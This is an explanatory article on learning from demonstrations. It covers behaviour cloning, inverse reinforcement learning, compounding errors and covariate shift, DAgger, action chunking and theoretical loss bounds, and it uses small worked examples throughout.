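# Learning rewards from demonstrations: failure in unvisited states, expert randomness and discount factors

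## Learning from demonstrations, and the states the expert never visits

Learning from demonstrations, or imitation learning, is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns a task by watching another agent do it. That agent is called the expert and is usually a human operator, though it can be an existing control program. The system is called the learner, and a demonstration is one recorded sequence of the expert's situations and actions. These methods are common in robotics and autonomous driving, where showing a task is often easier than specifying what counts as doing it well. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which most people can judge but few could specify.

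A learner can copy the expert's actions, or it can infer the expert's goal and work out its own actions from that. Either way, the demonstrations cover only the situations the expert got into, and a good expert avoids trouble. A careful driver seldom drifts onto the verge, so recordings of careful driving contain almost nothing about steering back from it. The learner drives less well and may end up on the verge.

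### States, policies and discounting

Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function that assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

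A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each action. Following a policy produces a run through the states, with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return of that run is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. The value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy. An optimal policy takes only the highest-valued actions in every state.

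The episode length H and the discount factor γ are easy to confuse because both involve time. H is the number of steps in one run of the task, while γ is the factor that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an agent with γ near zero short-sighted, whereas an agent with γ near one cares about later rewards almost as much as present ones. Discounting also keeps the return finite when a task never ends.

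The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), the usual measure of how far ahead an agent effectively looks. *POMRL* (2022), a paper on learning to plan, calls this sum the effective planning horizon. It is about 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and about 100 for γ = 0.99. The weights shrink gradually, so rewards at or beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its full weight.

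Changing the discount factor γ can change what an agent does even if its rewards stay the same. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one branch of a fork gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. Its discounted return is 50γ − 50γ², which is 12.5 at γ = 0.5 but about 0.5 at γ = 0.99. An agent with a moderate γ takes that branch, while agents with a very low or very high γ take the other.

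### A corridor and a side room

One small task will serve as the running example from here on. The expert begins in a start state and has three actions available.

| First action | What follows | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Take | A reward of 1 at once, and the run ends | 1 |
| Go | A corridor with no further choices, which pays 1.5 three steps later and ends the run | 0.9³ × 1.5 ≈ 1.09 |
| Turn | A side room with two doors, one worth +1 and one worth −1; either door ends the run | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, by the better door |

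Suppose the expert knows all this, discounts at γ = 0.9 and always picks the best action. Then it always takes the same walk down the corridor, so even a thousand demonstrations would be identical, and none would show the side room.

For the expert, going is better than taking by only 0.09, and taking becomes better once γ drops below about 0.874. That threshold corresponds to a planning horizon of just under eight steps, which is still longer than any run in this task.

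If the expert turned into the side room by accident, it would leave by the +1 door and lose only 1.09 − 0.9, or about 0.19. The value an expert would lose by taking one wrong action and then acting normally is called recoverability. A learner that turns by accident loses more because it has no data on the doors. If it picks one at random, the side room is worth nothing on average and the learner loses 1.09. If it reliably picks the −1 door, it loses 1.99. In both cases, only about 0.19 of the loss comes from the turn itself, and the rest comes from not knowing which door to take.

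Skalse and Abate point out that a policy can earn the highest possible expected return and still take bad actions in states that it reaches with probability zero. Here, an agent that always goes, but would choose the −1 door if someone put it in the side room, scores the same 1.09 as the expert, so its ordinary performance doesn't reveal the flaw.

### Copying the actions

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the expert's action from the state. It uses no reward and no further interaction with the environment. When the actions form a finite list, the usual training objective, which Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, derives from maximum likelihood, is to minimise

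L(θ) = −Σ ln π_θ(a | s),

where the sum runs over all recorded pairs of state s and expert action a, and θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy. Each term is large when the policy gives a low probability to what the expert actually did. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, the squared distance between the predicted and the recorded action commonly takes the place of the logarithm.

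In the example, the sum has terms for the start state and the corridor but none for the side room. Two policies that differ only in whether they choose the +1 or the −1 door there therefore have the same loss, and more demonstrations of the same kind will never distinguish them. The cloned learner's behavior in the side room depends on how its neural network, or whatever function it uses, happens to generalize from the states it trained on.

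The learner can end up in the side room even if the expert never does. Santana lists several reasons why a learner strays from the demonstrated path. The network may be too small to reproduce the expert's decisions, or there may be too few demonstrations. Sensors are noisy, controls lag, and the environment may not always respond the same way to the same action. Any of these can put the learner in a state that is rare or absent in its data.

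Covariate shift is the mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the learner meets when it acts. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, treat it as one of the main obstacles to relying on cloned policies, because one error can lead to an unfamiliar state where another is more likely. Researchers disagree about how fast such errors grow and under what conditions.

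The coverage of a dataset is the set of states and actions that its demonstrations contain often enough to learn from. A learner that goes 99 times out of 100 and turns once would do very well on a test that compares its actions with the expert's recorded ones, because it handles all the recorded states well. *Physical AI* concludes that a low imitation error does not guarantee success in use. Success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that come up when the robot acts for itself.

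How a learner can handle a gap in coverage depends on whether it can gather more data. In offline learning, it has only a fixed set of demonstrations. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes the typical data set as a log of states, actions and next states, without rewards. In online learning, the learner can also act in the environment or ask the expert more questions, so it could walk into the side room and ask which door to use. An offline learner has to guess or rely on an assumption from outside the data.

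### Inferring a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses the usual reinforcement learning problem of finding good behaviour for a given reward. It looks for a reward function that would explain the same demonstrations. The learner can then plan with that reward, including in states where it never saw the expert act.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. For a finite set of states, with a reward that depends only on the state, the condition is

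(P_E − P_a)(I − γP_E)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every alternative action a.

Here R lists the reward for each state, I is the identity matrix, and P_E and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under the expert's actions and under the alternative. The product (I − γP_E)⁻¹R gives the value of each state if the agent follows the expert's policy from then on. Multiplying this by P_E − P_a gives the difference in average next-state value between the expert's action and the alternative. The condition therefore holds when no single departure from the expert's policy leads, on average, to states of higher value.

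The feasible reward set contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour would be optimal. It always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal under it. An IRL method therefore needs a further rule for choosing among these rewards. Alexander (2018), in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, explains the rule that Ng and Russell used, which is to prefer rewards that separate the expert's action from the next best one by a wide margin, and among those to prefer small rewards that are non-zero in few states. These preferences are sensible, but they come from the method rather than the demonstrations.

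There is also the matter of how the expert's actions follow from its reward. Skalse and Abate call an assumption about this a behavioural model. The simplest is a deterministic expert, which always takes the same action in a state. A stochastic expert chooses at random, by design or habit. A noisy expert intends one action, but an error sometimes puts another in its place. Much of the IRL literature assumes a particular stochastic expert, the Boltzmann-rational one, which takes each action with a probability that rises with the action's value:

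P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/T),

where the sum runs over all the available actions b, Q is the action's value under optimal behaviour afterwards, and T is a temperature. A low temperature brings the expert close to always choosing the best action, and a high one makes its choices nearly uniform. At T = 0.1, an expert in the example would go about 65% of the time, take 26% of the time and turn 9% of the time. A thousand demonstrations from this expert would include roughly 90 visits to the side room, almost all of them ending at the +1 door. Whether the side room is a blank in the data thus depends on the kind of expert as well as on the task.

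One more tool concerns rewards that look different and amount to the same thing. Potential shaping takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and adds to the reward of each step the term

γΦ(next state) − Φ(state).

Engineers use shaping to speed up learning when rewards are rare or late (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) explains briefly why shaping leaves the best policies unchanged. Along a run, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, after discounting. Over T steps, only γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state) remains. The agent does not choose where it starts, so it cannot affect Φ(first state). In a run that never ends, γᵀΦ(last state) shrinks to zero if Φ is bounded, and in a run that ends, one can set Φ to zero at the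 last state.

In the example, let Φ be 1 in the side room and 0 everywhere else. Turning now gives an immediate reward of 0.9. The good door gives 1 − 1 = 0, and the bad door gives −1 − 1 = −2. Turning and then using the good door is still worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.9. All three choices keep their values, but someone who looked only at the doors' new rewards would conclude that the expert is indifferent to the good door and strongly averse to the bad one. The shaping terms also cancel only for the γ in the formula. An agent that planned with the same shaped reward at γ = 0.5 would value turning at 0.9, when its true value at that γ is 0.5.

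### Behaving like the expert, or finding out what it wants

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) distinguishes between using these methods to learn the reward for its own sake and using them to learn a policy as good as the expert's.

A learner that only needs a good policy may not need to recover the true reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. Gammelli and colleagues explain why by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation, such as speed or distance to the next car, with a weight vector w of length at most 1. If μ is the vector of expected discounted totals of each feature under a policy, the policy's value is w·μ.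 When the learner's μ is within a distance ε of the expert's, their values differ by at most ε for any such w, so the learner doesn't need to know the weights.

That is not enough for someone who wants to know the weights. Kang's examples include an economist who watches workers choose between job offers to recover their preferences, and a health researcher who wants to know how physicians trade risk against benefit when choosing treatments. A model that predicted every recorded choice but got the preferences wrong would not help either of them. Skalse and Abate, who are mainly concerned with recovering preferences, likewise say that whether the inferred preferences are the expert's real ones matters little for imitation, as long as they help the learner imitate, but is crucial for understanding the expert.

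If the aim is to reproduce the expert's behaviour, the doors in the side room matter in proportion to how often the learner reaches them, so a learner that never enters the room has nothing to fix. The doors matter even if nobody ever enters the room when the aim is to find the expert's preferences, because those include what the expert thinks of the doors.

A learned reward can still apply when the situation changes, and this was part of the case for IRL from the start. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, attribute to Russell the argument that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in how it responds to actions, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still applies and at most needs extending to new states. Gammelli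 and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly. A robot that has copied the expert's turns can fail at an intersection the expert never visited, but one that has worked out that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can choose a route through unfamiliar streets.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) write in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics it trained on, whereas a reward can "in principle" transfer. They qualify the claim because several rewards can fit the same demonstrations. If someone bricks up the corridor, the cloned learner still tries to go. A learner with the true reward would compare 1 for taking with 0.9 for turning, and take. But if taking is impossible as well, the best choice depends on the rewards behind the two doors, which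 the expert never went near.

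## The case for correcting the learner where it drifts

An online learner can query the expert about the doors in the side room. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) turned this idea into a general method in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. On this view, behaviour cloning fails because its data come only from the expert's own runs, so the expert must also label the states that the learner reaches.

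### How one slip can cost a whole run

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, had already shown that the loss from cloning can grow with the square of the episode length H. To see why, assume that the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, without discounting, and that the expert is deterministic. Let ε_t be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at step t in the states the expert visits, and let ε be the average of ε_t over the episode, so that ε₁ + … + ε_H = Hε.

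1. Until its first slip, the learner takes the same actions as the expert, so it meets the same states with the same probabilities. The chance that its first slip comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t.
2. After the slip, the learner may be in a state that the data do not cover, where its low error rate guarantees nothing. At worst it earns 0 on every remaining step while the expert would have earned 1. A first slip at step t costs at most H − t + 1, which is never more than H.
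3. Multiplying chance by cost and adding up the steps gives a loss of at most H(ε₁ + … + ε_H) = H × Hε = H²ε.

With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, a learner that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time can lose up to 10 of 100 reward units. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the loss is closer to εH(H + 1)/2, or about 5. It approaches 10 only if the mistakes come near the start of the run.

A three-state example shows that the bound is tight. A run begins in state A, which gives no reward. The expert's action leads to B, which gives a reward of 1 on each of the remaining 99 steps. The other action leads to C, which gives no reward and which the expert never visits. Suppose the learner picks the wrong action in A with probability 0.1 and copies the expert perfectly in B. Its average error rate over the expert's 100 steps is 0.1/100 = 0.001. If it stays in C after reaching it, it loses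 99 units of reward in one run out of ten, or 9.9 on average.

Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts a sequence and trains with the correct previous output as its input. In use, it has to rely on its own previous output instead. The expected number of mistakes is then

H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1))/(4ε) + 1/2,

which is what one gets if a mistake makes every later output wrong until a second mistake cancels it. For H = 100 and ε = 0.001 it comes to about 4.7 mistakes, where the training error would suggest 0.1.

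### When the expert could recover

State C determines how much of this loss an expert could prevent. If C has no exit, the wrong action in A loses 99 units no matter who acts afterwards. If C has an exit to B that the expert would take at once, the expert loses only 1 unit after the wrong action. The cloned learner still loses 99, because no demonstration included the exit.

Ross and colleagues proved a bound that uses this difference. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert at rate ε in the states the learner visits, and recoverability (the expert's loss from one wrong action) is at most u. Then the learner's total loss is at most uHε.

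The proof compares a series of mixed policies. In the first, the expert acts throughout. In the second, the learner takes step 1 and the expert does the rest. In the third, the learner takes steps 1 and 2, and so on until the learner acts throughout. Giving the learner one more step matters only if it disagrees with the expert at that step, and the loss is then at most u. Adding up the H changes gives a total loss of at most uHε. With the earlier numbers and u = 1, that is about 0.1 units instead of 10.

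The cloned learner doesn't get this benefit, even when C has an exit. In one run out of ten, it spends 99 steps in C taking the wrong action, so its error rate in the states it visits is about 0.1, a hundred times its rate in the states the expert visits. Reducing the loss to 0.1 requires making the learner accurate in C.

### DAgger

The method that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

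1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recorded states and actions, as in behaviour cloning.
2. The learner performs the task with its current policy, and the program records the states it visits.
3. The expert gives the action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. The program adds these labelled states to all the earlier data, and the learner trains again on the whole set.
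5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, after which the program returns the policy that did best in validation.

In early rounds the expert can take some of the actions itself, because a poor first policy may visit states that later policies never reach.

Training on the whole set matters for the guarantee. Each round tests the current policy in states that the policy itself produced. Under suitable conditions on the loss function, the average error over these tests approaches the error of the best single policy chosen with all the data. At least one policy in the series must do as well as the average, and so have a low error rate in its own states. Its loss is at most uHε plus a constant, where ε is the error of that best single policy. For this bound to hold, the number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to uH.

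This guarantee is useful only if ε and u are both small. For ε to be small, the learner's class of policies must contain one that fits the expert well in all the states gathered. At worst, as when C has no exit, u is about as large as H, and the bound is then no better than the one for cloning.

In the corridor task from the previous section, suppose the learner turns into the side room once in 100 runs. If it picks a door at random, its average loss is about 0.011 per run. After DAgger collects a label there, the learner leaves by the +1 door and the average loss falls to about 0.002. The label also shows which door the expert prefers, which would interest someone who wants to know the expert's reward. But DAgger collects labels only in states that the learner reaches, so it collects none in the side room if the learner never turns.

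Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. A person supplied the steering, and the learner was a simple linear controller working from a 25 × 19 pixel image. With cloning, more laps of data brought no improvement, because the laps were nearly identical and did not show how to recover from mistakes. With SMILe, an earlier interactive method by Ross and Bagnell, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds, while with DAgger it stopped falling off after 15. The same linear controller succeeded once the data changed, so its simplicity can't explain cloning's poor performance.

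In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned learner often ended up right against one and stayed there, because its data had no examples of getting unstuck. A learner trained with DAgger travelled about 3,000 units per stage on average, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where accuracy rose from 83.6% with cloning to 85.5% with DAgger. In this task, the learner's output affects only one part of its next input, the previous letter, so a mistake has less chance to spread.

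### Steering angles and other continuous actions

The bounds so far count disagreements with the expert, which makes sense when the actions are "left" and "right". But a learner that outputs a steering angle will almost never match the expert exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a learner estimates a smooth function from n exact samples. The learner's typical error shrinks like 1/n, but the probability that its estimate is not exactly right stays at 1, so ε = 1 and the bound H²ε is useless.

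One can measure the distance between the learner's and the expert's actions instead, but small distances may then grow. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that this can happen even when the dynamics are smooth, the expert is smooth and deterministic, and the effect of any push dies away exponentially, both when nobody steers and when the expert does. In some tasks of this kind, the learner's error when it controls the system is at least of the order of 1.05^H times the error that a good learner can reach on the expert's data, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the learned policy is. That factor is about 130 at H = 100 and about 17,000 at H = 200.

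The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations contain too little information to tell which system the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not reproduce the expert's actions. A learner that reproduces them will make at least one of the systems unstable, and its small errors will compound in that system. In a simulation of such a system, policies that applied no control or only random noise ended with smaller errors than every learned policy.

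The result holds for any offline training procedure, including inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction and offline reinforcement learning that knows the reward. It applies only if the learned policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and has the same amount of randomness everywhere. If the system may be unstable, these conditions are unnecessary, and no offline method avoids exponential error growth in the worst case. With discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial, and training with a logarithmic loss can sometimes remove it.

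These are worst cases, and they depend on the dynamics being unknown. With known dynamics, the learner could consider only policies that keep the system stable. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain cloning works when the expert's runs are spread widely enough around its usual path. This supports the idea that the location of the data matters, but the expert doesn't have to label the learner's own runs for cloning to work in that case.

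### Alternatives to asking again

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two common robotics practices that avoid querying the expert repeatedly.

In action chunking, the policy predicts a sequence of actions and the robot carries out several of them before the policy observes the state again. This open-loop execution helps when the system settles by itself after a disturbance. The learner's slightly wrong reactions can't feed back into the motion during a chunk, and the system's own stability shrinks the error before the next observation. Zhang and colleagues proved that with long enough chunks, the error in use is at most a constant multiple of the error on the expert's data, whatever the episode length. The chunks can be fairly short, but the robot has to carry them out, because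 predicting a long sequence and using only its first action does not help.

The guarantee fails if the system is unstable when left alone. Chunking performed very badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. It worked much better in a simulated tool-hanging task, where the learner chose target positions for the robot's hand and a fast low-level controller moved the hand there. That controller provides the stability chunking needs.

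For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding noise while the expert demonstrates. The robot carries out each of the expert's actions with a random disturbance, but the action is recorded as the expert chose it, without the disturbance. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, so the data include the expert's corrections. The disturbances spread most in the directions where errors grow fastest, where the learner most needs examples.

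If the recording keeps the disturbed actions, the learner copies the noise, which ruined performance on HalfCheetah when the noise was strong. The data should also include some undisturbed runs, since noise shifts the average path away from the one the expert normally takes. If half the runs are disturbed and half are not, and the expert keeps the system stable, the learned policy's error grows at most in proportion to the episode length instead of exponentially. On HalfCheetah this mix did about as well as DAgger, although the researchers collected all the data before training, without running the learned policy. In these tasks, the learner needed examples of recovery near the expert's path, and it made little difference whether its own mistakes had produced them.

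### Testing the explanation with DAgger

If action chunking helps because it limits compounding errors, then correcting those errors directly should make chunking less useful. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* with a simulated robot screwing a leg into a table top. Their policy predicted 15 actions from the two most recent camera frames, and they varied how many the robot carried out before the policy made a new prediction.

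The researchers used HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger in which a person decides where the learner needs correcting. After each failed run, the person marked the moment to step in, and the researchers reset the simulation to that point and recorded the expert finishing the task. They did this for three rounds, with 40 corrections per round, starting from policies trained on 200 demonstrations. If compounding errors were the main reason for long open-loop execution, the corrections should have helped most when the robot took a new observation after every action.

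When the expert's actions followed from what the policy could see, the corrections slightly reduced the best number of actions to carry out between observations. They had no noticeable effect on that number when the expert also relied on memory. Changing the expert had a much larger effect. In all four simulated tasks, policies trained on human demonstrations did best when they carried out several actions at a time, while policies trained on experts without memory did best when they took a new observation after every action or nearly so.

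Zeng and colleagues explain this with pauses. Suppose a person waits for ten steps before inserting a part. A policy that sees only two frames can't distinguish one step of waiting from nine, so both waiting and moving on look correct, and it may wait forever. Open-loop execution carries it through the pause. More labels from the same expert would contain the same ambiguity, but giving the policy more past frames helps. On a real robot that had to tip a single pill out of a bottle, the best two-frame policy executed eight actions at a time and succeeded in 75% of trials, while the best eight-frame policy executed two at a time and succeeded in 90%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the shift towards executing fewer actions at a time also appeared in the simulations, which used 500 runs per setting.

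This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that chunking helped even when the expert had no memory. The amount of data may explain much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues trained on 50 or 100 demonstrations in the tool-hanging task. With 100 demonstrations, Zeng and colleagues also found that a policy copying a memoryless expert did best with four actions at a time, but this preference disappeared with more data. So compounding errors seem to matter when data are scarce, while an expert's hidden memory can matter more once data are plentiful. However, the HG-DAgger test covered only one task and measured only the best length of open-loop execution. The corrections did fix basic failures such as missed insertions, so the test doesn't show that they are useless.

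### What correction costs

DAgger needs an expert who stays available after the demonstrations end. In the kart experiment, the expert labelled about 1,000 steering decisions in each of 20 rounds, or about 20,000 in total. Zeng and colleagues tried HG-DAgger with only five of the 15 execution lengths because each one required so much manual work.

Labels are easier to get when the expert is a program. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) study a common setup in which engineers train an expert in a simulator that reveals the full state, then use DAgger to copy it into a policy that receives only images. The expert can label any number of states, but if its choice of action depends on something the images don't show, more labels may not remove the learner's error.

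The learner also has to make its mistakes where they can be undone. The racing game puts a fallen kart back on the track, but this isn't possible for a car on a mountain road. Noise injection avoids running an untrained policy, but it disturbs the expert instead. Zhang and colleagues warn that random disturbances may be unsuitable for robots doing very delicate work.

If the learner cannot recover from a mistake, expert labels for the states that follow it don't help. In the three-state task without an exit from C, the learner would lose 9.9 units per run on average however many times the expert labeled C. Only fewer errors in A would reduce that loss, and the ordinary demonstrations already cover A.

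## The case that plain copying can suffice

The H²ε bound takes the learner's error rate ε as given and doesn't show how small ε becomes after a given number of demonstrations. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed the error rate and the resulting loss together. They found that behaviour cloning can avoid a loss that grows quadratically with H, even without expert labels for the states the learner visits, if the expert is deterministic and the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy.

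### Fitting whole runs

Their method is ordinary behaviour cloning with the same logarithmic loss as before, L(π) = −Σ ln π(a | s), where the sum is over every step of all n demonstrations. A step adds nothing to the loss if π gives the expert's action probability 1, about 0.11 if π gives it 0.9, and about 4.6 if π gives it 0.01.

This loss seems to grade one action at a time, but minimising it amounts to maximum-likelihood estimation of whole runs. When policy π is in control, the probability of a run is

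P(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × …

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The terms with P describe the environment and are the same for every policy, so they don't affect which policy is best. The remaining terms add up to −L(π), so the policy with the lowest log loss is the one that makes the recorded runs most probable, and the learner can find it without knowing P.

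Standard results on maximum likelihood then apply, with each run counting as one observation. They bound the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that don't overlap. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over runs is at most 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n, where |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from. The episode length H does not appear in this bound.

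### The chance of ever disagreeing

To get from distributions to rewards, suppose that either the learner or the expert drives, and that the other picks the action it would have taken in each state along the way. Let ρ be the probability that they disagree at least once in a run. The proof has three steps:

1. If the total reward of a run always lies between 0 and R, the learner's expected loss is at most Rρ. Runs without any disagreement cost nothing, and no run can cost more than R.
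2. The probability ρ is the same whoever drives. For any particular run, the probability that it occurs and that both agree throughout is a product of the environment's probabilities and both policies' probabilities for each action. Swapping the driver leaves this product unchanged, and adding it up over all runs gives 1 − ρ.
3. For a deterministic expert, ρ is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance.

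The second step deals with covariate shift. The data come from runs in which the expert chooses the actions, and the loss arises in runs in which the learner does, but ρ is the same for both. Suppose that a learner in the corridor task turns into the side room in 1% of runs. When the expert acts, the learner would disagree with it in the start state in 1% of runs. When the learner acts, it may also choose the wrong door after turning, but this second mistake can only happen in the 1% of runs in which it has already turned.

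Putting the steps together, Foster and colleagues proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n.

Here J is a policy's expected total reward, R is the upper limit on a run's total reward, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, n is the number of demonstrations, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. With a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most about 0.14R. For infinite classes, such as neural networks, a measure of the class's effective size replaces |Π|.

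The older calculation loses a factor of H because it multiplies two worst cases that can't occur together. In the three-state task with H = 100, a learner that errs in state A one time in ten has an average error rate of only 0.001 per step. Training on 1,000 demonstrations would not select this learner, even though that rate looks plausible for that much data, because every demonstration shows the right action in A. A policy that gives that action probability 0.9 has a log loss of about 105, while the expert's own policy has a loss of 0.

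Counting mistakes would work too if the class contained only deterministic policies and training reached zero mistakes. Stopping training early does less harm with the log loss. Foster and colleagues showed that a shortfall of ε_opt per demonstration in the log loss adds a term of order Rε_opt to the bound, whereas a comparable shortfall in the average number of mistakes per step can add RHε_opt.

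### Where the episode length can still enter

The bound has no explicit H, but R and |Π| can both grow with H. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, then R = H. |Π| depends on whether the learner uses one policy throughout or learns a separate one for each step. Without constants and δ, the bounds are as follows, where Πₕ is the largest class for any single step.

| Learner's policies | Total reward at most R | Up to 1 per step, so R = H |
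|---|---|---|
| Shared across steps | R ln\|Π\|/n | H ln\|Π\|/n |
| Separate for each step | HR ln\|Πₕ\|/n | H² ln\|Πₕ\|/n |

A task with 10 states and 3 actions has 3¹⁰ deterministic policies that ignore the time step, and the logarithm of that number is about 11. If the learner may choose a different policy at each of 100 steps, there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰, with a logarithm of about 1,099. A learner that chooses separately at each step can't use what it saw at step 5 when it meets the same state at step 50.

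So the quadratic loss does occur for learners that treat every step separately. Foster and colleagues point out that nearly all practical systems share parameters across steps, usually by running the same network at each one. For such systems, the loss grows in proportion to H when every step carries a reward, but does not grow with H when the total reward has a fixed limit, R. That limit has to account for disasters. If a crash loses 1,000 times the reward that a normal run earns, R is about 1,000 times larger, and so is the bound on the loss.

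### What the expert's labels can add

DAgger's guarantee in the previous section replaced one factor of H with the recoverability u. With shared parameters, the corresponding bound for DAgger is of order uH ln|Π|/n, which is no better than cloning's unless u is well below 1. Foster and colleagues proved that no other online method can do better across all policy classes. For any n and H, there is a task in which every method loses at least a constant times H/n, even if the expert labels every state the learner visits and a wrong action reduces the total reward by only 1.

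The task has two states, and the agent stays in its starting state for the whole run. Nearly all runs start in the first state, where there is no reward and both possible experts act alike. One run in 56n starts in the second state, where one possible expert always takes action a, the other always takes b, and the agent is rewarded only for matching the expert. In n training runs, the chance that any run starts in the second state is below 2%. Expert labels don't help because the learner can't choose where it starts. It has to guess which action to take in the second state, and a wrong guess loses H in reward whenever a run starts there.

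This lower bound still allows gains for particular policy classes. If the learner has a separate policy for each step, DAgger can reduce the loss from order R ln|Π|/n to order u ln|Π|/n, apart from logarithmic factors. Foster and colleagues describe a variant of the two-state task with an extra state where the expert's action reveals which expert it is. The expert never visits that state, so demonstrations don't include it, and nothing in DAgger directs the learner there. An online learner that deliberately visits it can identify the expert after a few runs.

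### Experiments with longer episodes

Foster and colleagues tested whether cloning gets worse as episodes get longer. In each experiment, the learner had the same network architecture as the expert but started from random weights. They scaled rewards so that the expert's average total reward per episode was at most 1 at every episode length.

In Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk, the researchers varied the episode length from 50 to 500 steps and the number of demonstrations from 5 to 500. The learner's loss was largely independent of episode length. In BeamRider, an Atari shooting game, they used lengths from 50 to 300 steps, and the loss fell slightly as episodes got longer, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more states and actions to learn from.

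In text generation, however, the loss rose as the required completion grew from 10 to 40 symbols, with the number of demonstrations fixed. A small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, had to complete strings of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. Foster and colleagues argue that longer strings need a more complex policy, so the effective size of the class grows with H. As a rough check, they measured the size of the expert network's weights, which also grew with H. In a simple driving game, both the weights and the loss grew much less.

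BeamRider is the cleaner of the two flat results. Walker2d has continuous actions, which a learner almost never matches exactly, so ρ is close to 1 and the theorem is not very informative there. Training with squared error also worked about as well on Walker2d as training with log loss. Still, the Walker2d result is useful evidence that a long episode doesn't have to make cloning fail in practice.

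### When the learner cannot represent the expert

The theorem assumes that the expert's policy is in the learner's class. If it isn't, training on log loss can select a far worse policy than the best one available. Suppose the class contains only two policies and runs last 100 steps. Policy A copies the expert perfectly except in a rare kind of run, one in 1,000, where it gives the expert's action probability 0 at some step. Policy B gives the expert's action probability 0.9 at every step, so it follows the expert through a whole run only about three times in 100,000. A is far better, but once a run of the rare kind appears in the data, A's log loss is infinite and training selects B.

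Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied this problem for both deterministic and stochastic experts. They examined the ratio of the learned policy's squared Hellinger distance from the expert to that of the best policy in the class. With log loss, this ratio can be infinite. If every policy gives the expert's actions some minimum probability, the ratio is finite but can still grow in proportion to H, even with unlimited data.

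Changing the loss doesn't remove this factor. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that any method that fits the policy one step at a time, including some interactive methods that query the expert, has a ratio of at least order H in some tasks. But the best policy's error in their example is only 2⁻ᴴ, so the result doesn't show that large errors grow in the same way.

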